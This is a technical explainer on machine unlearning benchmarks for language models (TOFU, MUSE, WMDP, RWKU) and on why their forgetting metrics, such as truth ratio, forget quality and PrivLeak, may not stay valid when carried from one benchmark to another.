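# Why safety evaluation metrics built on one benchmark often fail on others

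## What unlearning benchmarks contain and how they score a model

Much of what researchers know about the safety of large language models comes from benchmarks. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A benchmark is a dataset and a procedure for scoring models on it. The procedure uses a metric, a rule that turns a model's behaviour or internal state into a number. Researchers tend to design and check a metric on one dataset. Other people then use it on different data and models and interpret the number the same way, often without checking that it still measures the same thing.

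Machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest, is a good place to study the problem. European data protection law gives individuals a right to demand the erasure of their personal data, publishers have gone to court over articles in training data, and some safety researchers want to remove knowledge that would help with biological or cyber attacks before models are released. Suppose a developer reports that its model has forgotten hazardous biology, based on a metric that researchers checked on biographies of imaginary authors. Readers would need to know whether the metric also works for hazardous biology. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, found no commercial product that offers unlearning, but research papers regularly claim that a method removes particular knowledge, and they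 base those claims on scores.

The forget set is the data whose influence on the model should be removed, and the retain set is the data whose influence should be kept. The sure way to remove the forget set's influence is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. This is too expensive for a large model, so unlearning methods adjust the existing model instead. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the model's weights to make the forget-set text less probable. Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know" or disrupt its internal representations of the unwanted material. The usual goal is to match the behaviour of the retain model, which is a model trained from scratch without the forget set. If training a retain model is affordable, experimenters can measure how far an unlearned model falls short of it; otherwise, they need another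 standard.

Researchers usually test unlearning on four benchmarks from 2024: TOFU (invented authors), MUSE (news articles and novels), WMDP (hazardous science and computer security) and RWKU (famous people). Ren and colleagues choose these four as representative of the field. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in their paper on the shared software library *OpenUnlearning*, name the first three as the most cited and used. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language models. Papers on newer methods still report results on these benchmarks. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses TOFU and MUSE, and *TULIP* (September 2026) uses TOFU and WMDP.

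### Benchmarks that teach the model first

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) by having the language model GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, 4,000 pairs in all. They specified attributes such as each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance. An early batch generated without these instructions had many authors born in the 1970s and many book titles containing "tides" or "shadows".

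These authors are invented, so the experimenter must first teach the model about them through fine-tuning, a short further training run on a finished model, here five passes over the questions and answers. Fine-tuning raised the word overlap between the answers of Llama-2-7B (an open model from Meta) and the correct answers from 0.36 to 0.98, on a scale from 0 to 1. The unlearning method must then remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists 40, 200 or 400 questions to forget. For measuring damage, it lists 400 questions about the remaining invented authors, 100 about real authors and 117 about the world in general. A retain model takes little compute to produce here, because it needs only a second fine-tuning run that leaves out the authors in the forget set.

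Maini and colleagues used invented authors to represent private individuals, such as someone who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants the model to forget them. Inventing the authors let them control exactly how much the model had read about each one. They doubt that forgetting even has a clear meaning for a former president or a pop star, who appears throughout the training data.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same procedure to real text, using BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter novels. It fine-tunes a separate model on each, chosen because its earlier training did not include that text. Llama-2-7B, used for the news, came out before the articles, and ICLM-7B, used for the novels, had no Harry Potter books in its training data. The retain set for the news consists of other articles. For the novels, it consists of pages from a Harry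 Potter fan wiki, so a successful method should remove the books but keep general knowledge of their world. GPT-4 wrote questions about short excerpts, with answers copied word for word from the excerpt and usually only a phrase long. *MUSE* scores a model on six properties. Three concern the data's owner, who wants the model not to reproduce the text, answer questions about it, or show signs of having trained on it. The other three concern the developer, who wants the model to keep its general ability, even after large or repeated unlearning requests.

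The retain model, called the retrained model in this paper, shows why forgetting does not mean a score of zero. It had never seen the forget set, yet it scored 33.1 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers on the news questions and 28.9 on the questions about the novels. The models trained on everything scored 63.9 and 59.4. Plain gradient ascent reduced those scores to 0.0, but it also reduced the retain-set score to 0.0 because the model had stopped giving useful answers to anything.

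### Benchmarks that start from what the model already knows

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests what a model already learned in pretraining, the original long training run on a large general corpus. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had experts write four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. They report 4,157 questions; the version in current use, according to *TULIP*, has 3,668, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 computer security and 408 chemistry. Unlearning methods use a separate forget set of biology papers and passages from the code-hosting site GitHub, not the questions themselves, and commonly use Wikipedia text as the retain set. TOFU's original procedure, by contrast, uses the same questions to teach the model, to make it forget and to test it. Dorna and colleagues worried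 that this inflates the scores, and switched to reworded questions.

WMDP's questions test knowledge that leads up to hazardous facts, is closely related to them, or forms a component of them. Li and colleagues left out the most hazardous facts because publishing them would help attackers. A WMDP score is therefore only indirect evidence of whether a model has hazardous knowledge. The researchers tested this link in biology with 122 questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the public questions as a proxy, though the evidence comes from one unlearning method and one subject.

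Li and colleagues report that their method lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the security questions, where guessing gives 25%. To check what the model retained, they used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects (58.5% before, 57.0% after), and MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Papers still follow this pattern. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) bases its claims about hazardous knowledge on lower WMDP accuracy and slightly higher MMLU accuracy than a rival method.

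RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) also begins with an off-the-shelf model. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) took a public ranking of famous people, sorted them by Wikipedia page views and kept the top 200. They supply the name of the person to forget but no forget set or retain set. They argue that a model may have learned a fact about Stephen King from any number of documents, and that finding them all is very hard. Instead, they have the model write texts about the person and then run the unlearning method on those texts.

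The tests consist of 13,131 prompts: 3,268 sentences with a blank to fill, 2,879 direct questions, and 6,984 adversarial prompts designed to elicit the answer through role play, translation or seven other tricks. GPT-4 drafted the prompts from Wikipedia, and Jin and colleagues kept only those that Llama 3 8B, a later model from Meta, could already answer. Another 11,379 prompts cover neighbouring facts. After unlearning Stephen King, a model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

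RWKU tests the removal of knowledge that a model learned in pretraining, so users of the benchmark, such as *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), don't first add the facts by fine-tuning. Their methods differ in other ways. That paper removes knowledge of one person at a time and averages over ten people, while *RepSelect* (2026) removes knowledge of ten people at once, uses ready-made passages about them as the forget set, and reports its main result on the fill-in-the-blank prompts alone. Jin and colleagues averaged over 100 separate removals. The three sets of RWKU results are therefore not directly comparable.

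| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Where the knowledge comes from | Main scores for forgetting | Retain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors | Fine-tuning on questions and answers | Truth ratio, forget quality | Yes |
| MUSE | BBC news articles; Harry Potter novels | Fine-tuning on the text | ROUGE overlap, membership inference | Yes |
| WMDP | Hazardous biology and computer security | Pretraining | Multiple-choice accuracy | None supplied |
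| RWKU | Facts about 200 famous people | Pretraining | ROUGE overlap, membership inference | None supplied |

The table omits WMDP's chemistry questions because Li and colleagues use them only to measure what a model knows. They were unsure whether removing chemistry knowledge would be worth the loss of general ability.

### Scores based on the answer

The most direct way to look for a fact is to ask how probable the model finds it. Given a question $q$ and an answer $a$ that is $|a|$ tokens long, TOFU uses

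$$P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$$

TOFU's formula multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to each successive token of the answer, then takes the nth root, where n is the number of tokens in the answer. Without the root, every long answer would look improbable. The definition of answer probability varies between papers. Ren and colleagues define it as the plain average of the token probabilities. For a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, TOFU's formula gives 0.3 and the plain average gives 0.5.

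Probability concerns an answer that the experimenter supplies. ROUGE concerns the text that the model actually writes. The variant that TOFU and RWKU use, ROUGE-L recall, takes the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in the model's answer and the reference answer, and divides its length by the length of the reference:

$$\text{ROUGE-L recall} = \frac{\text{length of longest common word sequence}}{\text{length of reference answer}}$$

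One of TOFU's reference answers is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that repeats the sentence but ends it with "Romance" gets the fact wrong and still matches eight of the ten words, for a ROUGE score of 0.8. This probably explains much of the 0.36 that Llama-2-7B scored before it was trained on any information about TOFU's authors. MUSE uses ROUGE in two tests. It tests verbatim memory by giving the model the opening of a passage and comparing its continuation with the real one, and it tests knowledge by comparing the model's answers to questions with reference answers.

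Extraction strength measures how much of an answer the model needs to see before it can finish the rest. For a reference answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, Dorna and colleagues define it in effect as

$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{1}{|y|}\,\min\{k : \text{given } x \text{ and the first } k \text{ tokens of } y,\ \text{the model writes the rest exactly}\}$$

If a model needs the first three tokens of a ten-token answer to complete the rest without error, its extraction strength is 0.7. If it needs nine after unlearning, the value falls to 0.1. A closely related metric, exact memorisation, is the share of tokens in the answer that the model predicts correctly when given all the preceding ones. Dorna and colleagues tested a dozen such metrics against one another, and extraction strength performed best.

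Multiple-choice accuracy, WMDP's metric, is simpler to compute. The scoring program gives the model a question with four options and takes as its answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model scores highest as the next token. A model with no relevant knowledge should get about 25% right, so successful unlearning means a fall to that level, and a lower score is no additional success. Li and colleagues hold that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but that a high score does not prove a model dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine what it knows. The claim about low scores is the one that matters for unlearning, and it assumes that a model with the knowledge would pick the right letter.

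### Truth ratio and forget quality

Maini and colleagues wanted a score that would catch a model that no longer recites the answer but still leans towards it. For each question they had GPT-4 write a paraphrase of the correct answer, $\tilde{a}$, and five false answers with the same sentence pattern, which make up the set $\mathcal{A}$. The truth ratio is

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat{a}\in\mathcal{A}} P(\hat{a}\mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a}\mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

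The numerator is the arithmetic mean of the five false answers' length-adjusted probabilities, and the denominator is the length-adjusted probability of a paraphrase of the true answer. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning makes one particular wording of the truth unusually probable, and they want to measure knowledge of the fact in any wording.

Suppose the false answers have probabilities 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.03, which average 0.02, and the paraphrased true answer has probability 0.10. The ratio is 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2, so the true answer is five times as likely as the average false one. If an unlearning method then lowers the true answer's probability to 0.025 and leaves the false ones unchanged, the ratio rises to 0.02 / 0.025 = 0.8, and the true answer is only 1.25 times as likely as the average false one.

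Whether a higher truth ratio means more or less remaining knowledge depends on the paper. Dorna and colleagues redefine the ratio as the true answer's probability divided by the sum of the true and false probabilities, so higher values mean more knowledge. The same example then gives 0.83 before unlearning and 0.56 after. A truth ratio of 0.8 indicates little remaining knowledge under the first definition but a lot under the second.

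Even with the definition settled, 0.8 on one question does not establish forgetting, because a model that never read about the author might produce 0.6 or 1.3, depending on how plausible the false answers happen to sound. TOFU therefore compares the unlearned model with the retain model across the whole forget set. Each model yields one truth ratio per question, and each collection of ratios has a cumulative curve, $F(r)$, the share of questions with a ratio of at most $r$. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard statistical test, finds the widest vertical gap between the two curves,

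$$D = \sup_r \left| F_{\text{unlearned}}(r) - F_{\text{retain}}(r) \right|$$

and converts it into a p-value: the probability of a gap at least that wide if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This p-value is forget quality. A high value means that the test cannot tell the unlearned model from one that never saw the data. A Llama-2-7B model that had trained on all the authors, compared with a retain model on the 10% forget set, came out at about 2 in 10 billion billion. None of the four simple methods that Maini and colleagues tried on the smallest forget set reached 0.05, the usual threshold, and on the larger sets the models with high forget quality had become unusable.

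A p-value used as a score depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the gap. With 400 questions, the test rejects equality at the 0.05 level once $D$ exceeds roughly 0.10. With 40 questions, $D$ must exceed about 0.30. An unlearned model whose curve lies 0.20 away from the retain model's would therefore pass on the smallest forget set and fail on the largest. The threshold is also a choice. Lizzo and Heck (2026) use 0.1 in *Unlearning in LLMs*, a survey that ranks methods on TOFU.

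Forget quality measures only what the model has lost. TOFU measures what the model has kept with model utility, which combines answer probability, ROUGE and a version of the truth ratio on each of the three sets of questions that the model should still answer. Maini and colleagues take the harmonic mean of these nine numbers so that a single very low score sharply reduces the result. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.81 and a harmonic mean of 0.31.

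### Traces of training

The remaining metrics use membership inference attacks instead of questions and answers. These attacks estimate whether a given text was part of a model's training data, usually from the probability the model assigns to it. The simplest version uses the model's average prediction error on the text, known as the loss. Min-K% Prob, the version in MUSE, uses only the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities, because a text that the model has trained on contains few tokens that it rates as very improbable.

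Lee and colleagues apply the attack to the forget set and to a holdout set, similar texts that no version of the model ever trained on. They summarise the result as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen text from one set scores higher than one from the other. At 0.5 the attacker learns nothing, and a value far from 0.5 in either direction gives the training history away. Since two samples of text are never perfectly alike, they compare the result with the retain model's own:

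$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retain}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retain}}}$$

On the news articles, the retain model had an AUC of 0.47. The model trained on everything had an AUC near 0, so its PrivLeak was about −100%. A large positive PrivLeak means that unlearning went too far and made the text suspiciously improbable. Two metrics can give very different results for the same model. A model unlearned with one version of gradient ascent, which adds training on the retain set to limit the damage, scored 31.0 on the news questions. This was close to the retain model's 33.1, which suggests nearly perfect forgetting. But its PrivLeak was 108%, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.98, so an attacker could identify the supposedly forgotten articles almost without error.

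RWKU also includes a looser form of membership inference. It has no retain model, so it compares the loss on texts about the forgotten person with the loss on unrelated texts. The first should be clearly higher if unlearning has worked. Forget quality and PrivLeak both require a retain model, so computing either on WMDP or RWKU would mean first pretraining a model on a corpus that leaves the material out. WMDP and RWKU, the two benchmarks that test real, pretrained knowledge, therefore lack a direct standard for success.

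Researchers can still apply the other metrics to different benchmarks, and software now makes this easy. Dorna and colleagues built a library that lets users run metrics from one benchmark on another. To run PrivLeak on TOFU, they generated a new set of invented authors as the holdout. They also warn that reusing metrics this way can mislead. ROUGE works tolerably on MUSE's questions because the right answer is a short phrase, so a model whose output overlaps with it more or less knows the answer. TOFU's answers are full sentences, so ROUGE may reward a model for reproducing the sentence pattern. Yet these two benchmarks are similar in that both teach their facts by fine-tuning and use questions and answers written by GPT-4. The difference between settings is much larger when a developer relies on tests with invented authors to certify that a model has lost hazardous biology knowledge.

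## What it means for a metric to be valid and for its validity to carry over

A metric's validity is how far the evidence supports a particular interpretation of its scores. A developer relies on it when using a metric checked on facts about invented authors to decide whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge of biology. The idea comes from psychology and education, where researchers have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as anxiety or mathematical ability. The American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (current edition 2014) attaches validity to an interpretation of scores for a stated use, and considers it incorrect to speak of a test's validity without saying which interpretation is meant. A mathematics exam may be good evidence about which course a pupil should take next, but it doesn't follow that a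 school should use it to decide who moves up a year.

WMDP scores allow several interpretations too. Li and colleagues' unlearned model answered 29.3% of the biology questions correctly. Concluding that the model picks the right letter slightly more often than a guesser would needs almost no further support. Concluding that it no longer has the knowledge the questions ask about needs more evidence, and concluding that it would be of little use to a person trying to make a weapon needs more still. Whether WMDP is valid therefore depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score.

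Under the *Standards*, anyone who proposes a new use for a test has to evaluate the evidence for that use. In unlearning, this responsibility would fall on anyone who takes a metric from TOFU and runs it on WMDP, not only on the metric's designers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper about comparing the success rates of attacks on AI systems, argues that using the same procedure in two settings is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. In unlearning, for example, using ROUGE on both MUSE and TOFU is not sufficient, because it suits MUSE's short answers better than TOFU's long ones. Conversely, a multiple-choice test on one benchmark and a short-answer test on another could both be sound measures of knowledge.

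Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt the social scientists' approach for use with generative AI. Their framework has four levels: a broad concept, the precise definition that researchers adopt for it, the instrument that measures it, and the resulting measurements. Errors can arise at any step between these levels. For unlearning, the broad concept is "forgetting". Researchers define it in incompatible ways, so many of the problems start before anybody builds an instrument.

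### Four kinds of evidence

Psychologists traditionally distinguished several types of validity. The current *Standards* treat them as different kinds of evidence for or against one interpretation. The older names are still common in work on AI, and are useful for working out what an experiment supports.

Content validity concerns whether an evaluation covers the full scope of a property or only the part that is easy to measure (*Measurement Without Validity*, 2026). Suppose a publisher wants a model to forget a novel, and the evaluator tests it on passages from that novel. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that metrics could indicate success on such a test yet show no notable unlearning on fan fiction derived from the same book. The test covers enough if the publisher cares only about copied passages, but too little if the publisher also wants the characters and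 plot gone.

Evidence of convergent validity comes from agreement between measures of the same property. Two of MUSE's scores disagreed about one unlearned model, which did well on the news questions and badly on the membership inference test. If both scores are supposed to show that training on the articles has left no trace, at least one of them is misleading. There is no conflict if the question score shows only that the model can't answer and the attack shows only that its training history is detectable. (With enough models, researchers can test for this kind of agreement statistically.)

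Discriminant validity requires that a score not vary with properties it isn't meant to measure. Plain gradient ascent scored zero on MUSE's news questions because the model had collapsed generally, not because it had forgotten selectively. The retain-set score revealed the collapse in that case, but a second score only detects damage that affects it.

A metric has predictive validity if its scores forecast an outcome that people care about. For WMDP, that outcome would be how much a model actually helps someone with bad intentions. Li and colleagues took a step in this direction by comparing the public questions with 122 withheld ones, but both sets test knowledge, and the researchers scored them at about the same time. A predictive study would have to give people the original and unlearned models for a harmless stand-in task, such as planning a difficult laboratory procedure, and check whether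 the WMDP scores forecast how well people did.

### What benchmark papers report about validity

Research outside unlearning is often careless about this too. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks to find out how their makers had supported the claims they made. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles, published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened out articles that did not introduce a suitable benchmark, which left 522, and 29 experts reviewed those by hand and kept 445. For each one, a reviewer answered 21 questions about the property the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

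Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but Bean and colleagues judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only about two benchmarks in five therefore had an explicit, widely agreed definition. Definitions in alignment benchmarks, such as those of "harmlessness", were often contested. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% included constructed tasks. About one in eight took all their items from readily available datasets. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

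The review found that 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what it claimed to. This figure probably overstates how well the benchmarks were validated, because it includes articles that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Fewer articles made comparisons that could have exposed a problem: 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar properties, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

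The percentages are somewhat uncertain because most articles had one main reviewer. When two people independently reviewed 46 of them, their agreement averaged 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences. Still, only a very large error would change the general pattern.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, with a checklist for each:

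1. Define the property precisely, and measure its components separately.
2. Measure that property alone, for example by checking whether a demanding answer format lowers the scores.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of possible tasks.
4. When reusing a dataset, report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Test whether the items have leaked into training data, and hold some back.
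6. Report sample sizes and uncertainty.
7. Study the errors, to see whether models fail for the intended reason.
8. Explain why the tasks and scoring support the claims.

They apply the list to GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school mathematics problems. They conclude that it is generally a valid measure of performance on such problems, but they are more doubtful that its scores are evidence of "logical reasoning". GSM8K's creators named reading comprehension as one source of difficulty, so a model might fail a problem because it misread the question.

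The first recommendation is hard to follow when evaluating unlearning. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most studies judge what a model remembers from its output on particular tasks, but differ on which outputs count as remembering. Even a benchmark that met all eight recommendations could be trusted only on its own data. Only the fourth recommendation deals with moving from one dataset to another, and it covers reusing questions, not applying the same metric to a different kind of question.

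### The argument for reusing a metric

People who apply a metric to a new benchmark seldom spell out their reasoning. Written as an argument, it would go roughly like this:

1. On benchmark A, the metric separates models that know the target facts from models that don't.
2. Benchmark B resembles A in the respects that matter to the metric.
3. Therefore the metric also separates knowing from unknowing models on B.

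Researchers can test the first premise directly by training some models with the facts and some without, and a few have done so. Dorna and colleagues trained 60 small models on variants of TOFU, half with the facts about 20 of its authors and half without. Their results are real evidence about those metrics on TOFU.

The second premise gets much less attention. Which respects matter depends on the metric. ROUGE is sensitive to the length and phrasing of answers, while answer probability is sensitive to how often the model has read one particular wording. Any metric might be sensitive to how the model acquired the facts, to the model's size, and to what has happened to the model since. The last of these is easy to overlook, and someone may check a metric on models that never learned the facts, then use it on models that learned them and underwent training designed to bring the score down.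 *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, describes this as a general problem, in which a score can follow its target well until people start selecting or training models on the score, and may then stop following it.

Dorna and colleagues did all their checks on one TOFU task and one model with about a billion parameters, Llama 3.2 1B. Nearly a year later, *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) proposed a new metric based on a model's internal activity and compared it with 19 others. The comparison again used 30 models with the knowledge and 30 without, on the same TOFU task, with the instruction-following version of the same model. Reusing the set-up was sensible because it makes the new metric comparable with the old ones, but the evidence for these 20 metrics supports premise 1 only on TOFU and doesn't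 bear on premise 2.

*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, was more cautious. It did not assume that the results from TOFU would hold for its own models, and repeated the checks on them. This is expensive, and it may be impossible to do properly for knowledge from pretraining, since somebody would have to pretrain large models with and without the material. The cost partly explains why people assume premise 2, but the check is still necessary.

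### Four ways the argument fails

*The threshold shifts.* Suppose a metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher scores indicate more remaining knowledge. On benchmark A, models that know the facts score 0.8 and models that don't score 0.2, so the evaluator sets the threshold halfway, at 0.5. On benchmark B, models that know the facts score 0.45 and models that don't score 0.15. The metric still ranks every model that knows the facts above every model that doesn't, so its AUC is 1 on both benchmarks. But every model scores below 0.5 on B, so the evaluator concludes that all of them have forgotten the facts, including models that nobody has tried to unlearn. A threshold of 0.3 would sort them correctly, but the evaluator can't find it without some models whose knowledge of B's facts is already established.

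Scores on existing benchmarks differ enough to cause this. Llama-2-7B had a ROUGE score of 0.36 on TOFU's questions before it was trained on TOFU and 0.98 afterwards, so a cut-off halfway between them would be 0.67. After training on MUSE's news articles, the same model scored 0.64 on questions about them. By TOFU's cut-off, it would count as having forgotten the news before unlearning began. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks' answers differ in length, but a fixed cut-off doesn't adjust for that. For each metric, Dorna and colleagues choose the cut-off that classifies their TOFU models most accurately, then use it in their later tests. This is reasonable for further work on TOFU but risky on any other benchmark.

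*The order of the models reverses.* If models with the knowledge score lower than models without it, adjusting the cut-off doesn't help. ROUGE could produce this result. On TOFU's question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, a model that gets the genre wrong but copies the reference answer's sentence pattern scores 0.8. A model that knows the fact and replies "Historical Fiction" matches two of the ten words and scores 0.2. Fine-tuning on TOFU teaches the pattern together with the facts, so models with the knowledge mostly answer in full sentences and the problem stays hidden. Models that learned their facts from ordinary text weren't trained to answer this way. If they tend to answer briefly, the metric's AUC on a benchmark with long reference answers could fall below 0.5, which is worse than chance.

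*The score comes to mean something else.* *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the TOFU benchmark. It reports forget quality as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is ideal and the usual threshold of 0.05 is about −1.3. On the smallest forget set, a Llama 3.1 8B model scored −20.73 before unlearning and −5.03 after gradient ascent, apparently a large improvement. Yet when asked about one of the authors it was supposed to forget, the model still answered, word for word, that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

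Forget quality relies on the probabilities of paraphrases of the correct answers. These are a fair sign of knowledge in a model that has only had ordinary fine-tuning, but gradient ascent seems to have disturbed them while the original sentences stayed very likely. When Cho and colleagues recalculated forget quality with the original sentences, it dropped from −5.03 to −31.05. The first score was already a clear fail, so anyone who used the metric only as a pass mark would have reached the right verdict. But it would mislead anyone who ranks methods by how much they improve the score, as many papers do.

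In this example, the treatment of the model changed while the dataset stayed the same, so a metric's validity has to carry over to new unlearning methods as well as to new data. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) observes that researchers have hardly studied when probability, ROUGE, multiple-choice accuracy and extraction strength fail. The paper uses another language model to judge the answers, because such judgements are often more accurate than the classical scores.

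*A necessary input is missing.* Forget quality and PrivLeak require a retain model, and no one has one for WMDP or RWKU. Jia and colleagues left two kinds of metric out of their experiments for similar reasons. The first, comparing a model's outputs with those of an exactly retrained model, would be the obvious test, but retraining takes too much compute. The second, a question-and-answer test of everything a model could infer from the forget set, would also be informative, but writing one is about as hard as the unlearning problem itself.

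A missing input stops the calculation, which prevents a wrong number unless people work around the gap. Yoon, Jun and No point out in a 2026 position paper that several later studies used TOFU without its retain model and counted a model as having forgotten when it no longer reproduced the answers. These studies kept the benchmark's name and questions but changed what its results mean.

### When the unlearning method is at fault

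A metric can also be valid on a new benchmark and show that a method fails there. Suppose an unlearning method lowers a model's score on TOFU to that of a model that never learned the material, but leaves its score high on WMDP. The metric may be wrong about WMDP, or it may be right, and the method works on invented authors but not on biology. In the second case, the method's success has failed to transfer, and the metric has measured that failure correctly.

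Two findings give good reason to expect methods to fail in this way, though neither counts against the metrics. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* cites evidence that unlearning in one language may not carry over to others, so a model might forget a fact in English and still give it in Korean. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, warn that tests on facts learned in fine-tuning may make unlearning methods look more robust than they are on facts learned in pretraining.

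An evaluator can't determine from the scores alone which explanation is right. That takes models whose knowledge of B's facts has been established in some other way, such as by controlling their training data. If the metric gives high scores to models that have the facts and low scores to models that never had them, a high score after unlearning probably means the unlearning failed. This check is weaker than it looks when the unlearned models differ from both groups, as Cho and colleagues' example showed, but without it the evaluator has very little evidence for choosing between the explanations.

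The distinction affects how much weight to give the most direct experiment on changing the test data. For each forget set, Jia and colleagues built a second set of related texts. They briefly fine-tuned a model on the forget set, collected sentences to which the model then assigned higher probability, and altered those sentences to move them further from the originals in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings are represented by nearby points. They then applied unlearning to the original forget set and ran the metrics on both sets. The experiment covered three models, two unlearning methods and three subjects (a fantasy novel, toxic comments and material on biological weapons).

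In 61.1% of cases, the metrics gave inconsistent results for the two sets, usually because the related texts appeared less thoroughly forgotten. Jia and colleagues conclude that the metrics are unreliable, since they can indicate success on the forget set while related knowledge survives. This is a fair criticism of interpreting a low score as "the model no longer knows about this subject". But the metrics may have been correct about both sets of texts, because the method could have removed the exact sentences and left the related ones alone. In that case the metric is sound, and the fault lies with the method or the broad conclusion. Jia and colleagues also used a fairly loose criterion, counting two sets of scores as inconsistent if their averages differed by more than half a standard deviation. For two bell-shaped distributions exactly that far apart, a random score from the higher one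 exceeds a random score from the lower one only about 64% of the time.

### Three things that people call forgetting

Whether those metrics were right depends on what forgetting the novel was supposed to mean. Jia and colleagues distinguish removing particular data, as if the model had never trained on it, from removing all the knowledge and behaviour that a model could derive from that data. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, divide the field into exact, approximate and heuristic unlearning, and note that each has its own tests. It helps to separate three properties when judging metrics.

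**Matching a retain model.** Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state this usual goal of unlearning formally. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the forget set and $R$ the rest. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the data, so training on $R$ can produce many slightly different models $\Theta_R$. If $\Theta'$ is the model after unlearning, exact unlearning requires

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$$

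where $\mathcal{L}$ stands for the probability distribution over possible models. Approximate unlearning requires only that the distance between the two distributions is at most some tolerance $\tau$. The distance can concern the models' weights or their behaviour on a set of prompts.

Cho and colleagues designed a metric for the version that concerns behaviour. For each question, they sample 100 answers from the retain model and 100 from the unlearned one, and ask how probable each model finds the other's answers:

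$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{retain}}}\!\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{retain}}(x)}{p_{\text{unlearned}}(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{unlearned}}}\!\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{unlearned}}(x)}{p_{\text{retain}}(x)}\right]$$

FADE is zero if the unlearned model and the retain model give the same answers with the same probabilities. Suppose the retain model, which was trained without any data about an author, outputs "Romance" half the time and "Crime" half the time. An unlearned model that outputs "Romance" 90% of the time and "Crime" 10% of the time has a FADE of about 0.88, although it contains no more information about the author than the retain model does. On TOFU, several methods with near-optimal forget quality produced models with a higher FADE than the original model had before unlearning.

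**No longer showing the knowledge** only requires the model to stop producing certain content when people ask for it. WMDP and RWKU largely test this. Somebody has to decide what counts as showing the knowledge, because the training data can't determine it. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must not help with bombs should refuse only step-by-step instructions or also general chemistry, and whether forgetting Stephen King includes his biography, his plots, quotations from his books, or the films based on them.

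**Holding no information about the fact.** Deeb and Roger want to know whether anything about the fact remains in the model's weights, even if no ordinary prompt brings it out. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, which was 1948. Imagine an alternative history in which it was 1949, and in which the training data reports 1949. If an unlearning method has truly removed the fact, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way between the two histories. Formally, let $Y$ be the correct answer, treated as a random variable with two possible values, let $\theta$ be the weights after training and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. The requirement is

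$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

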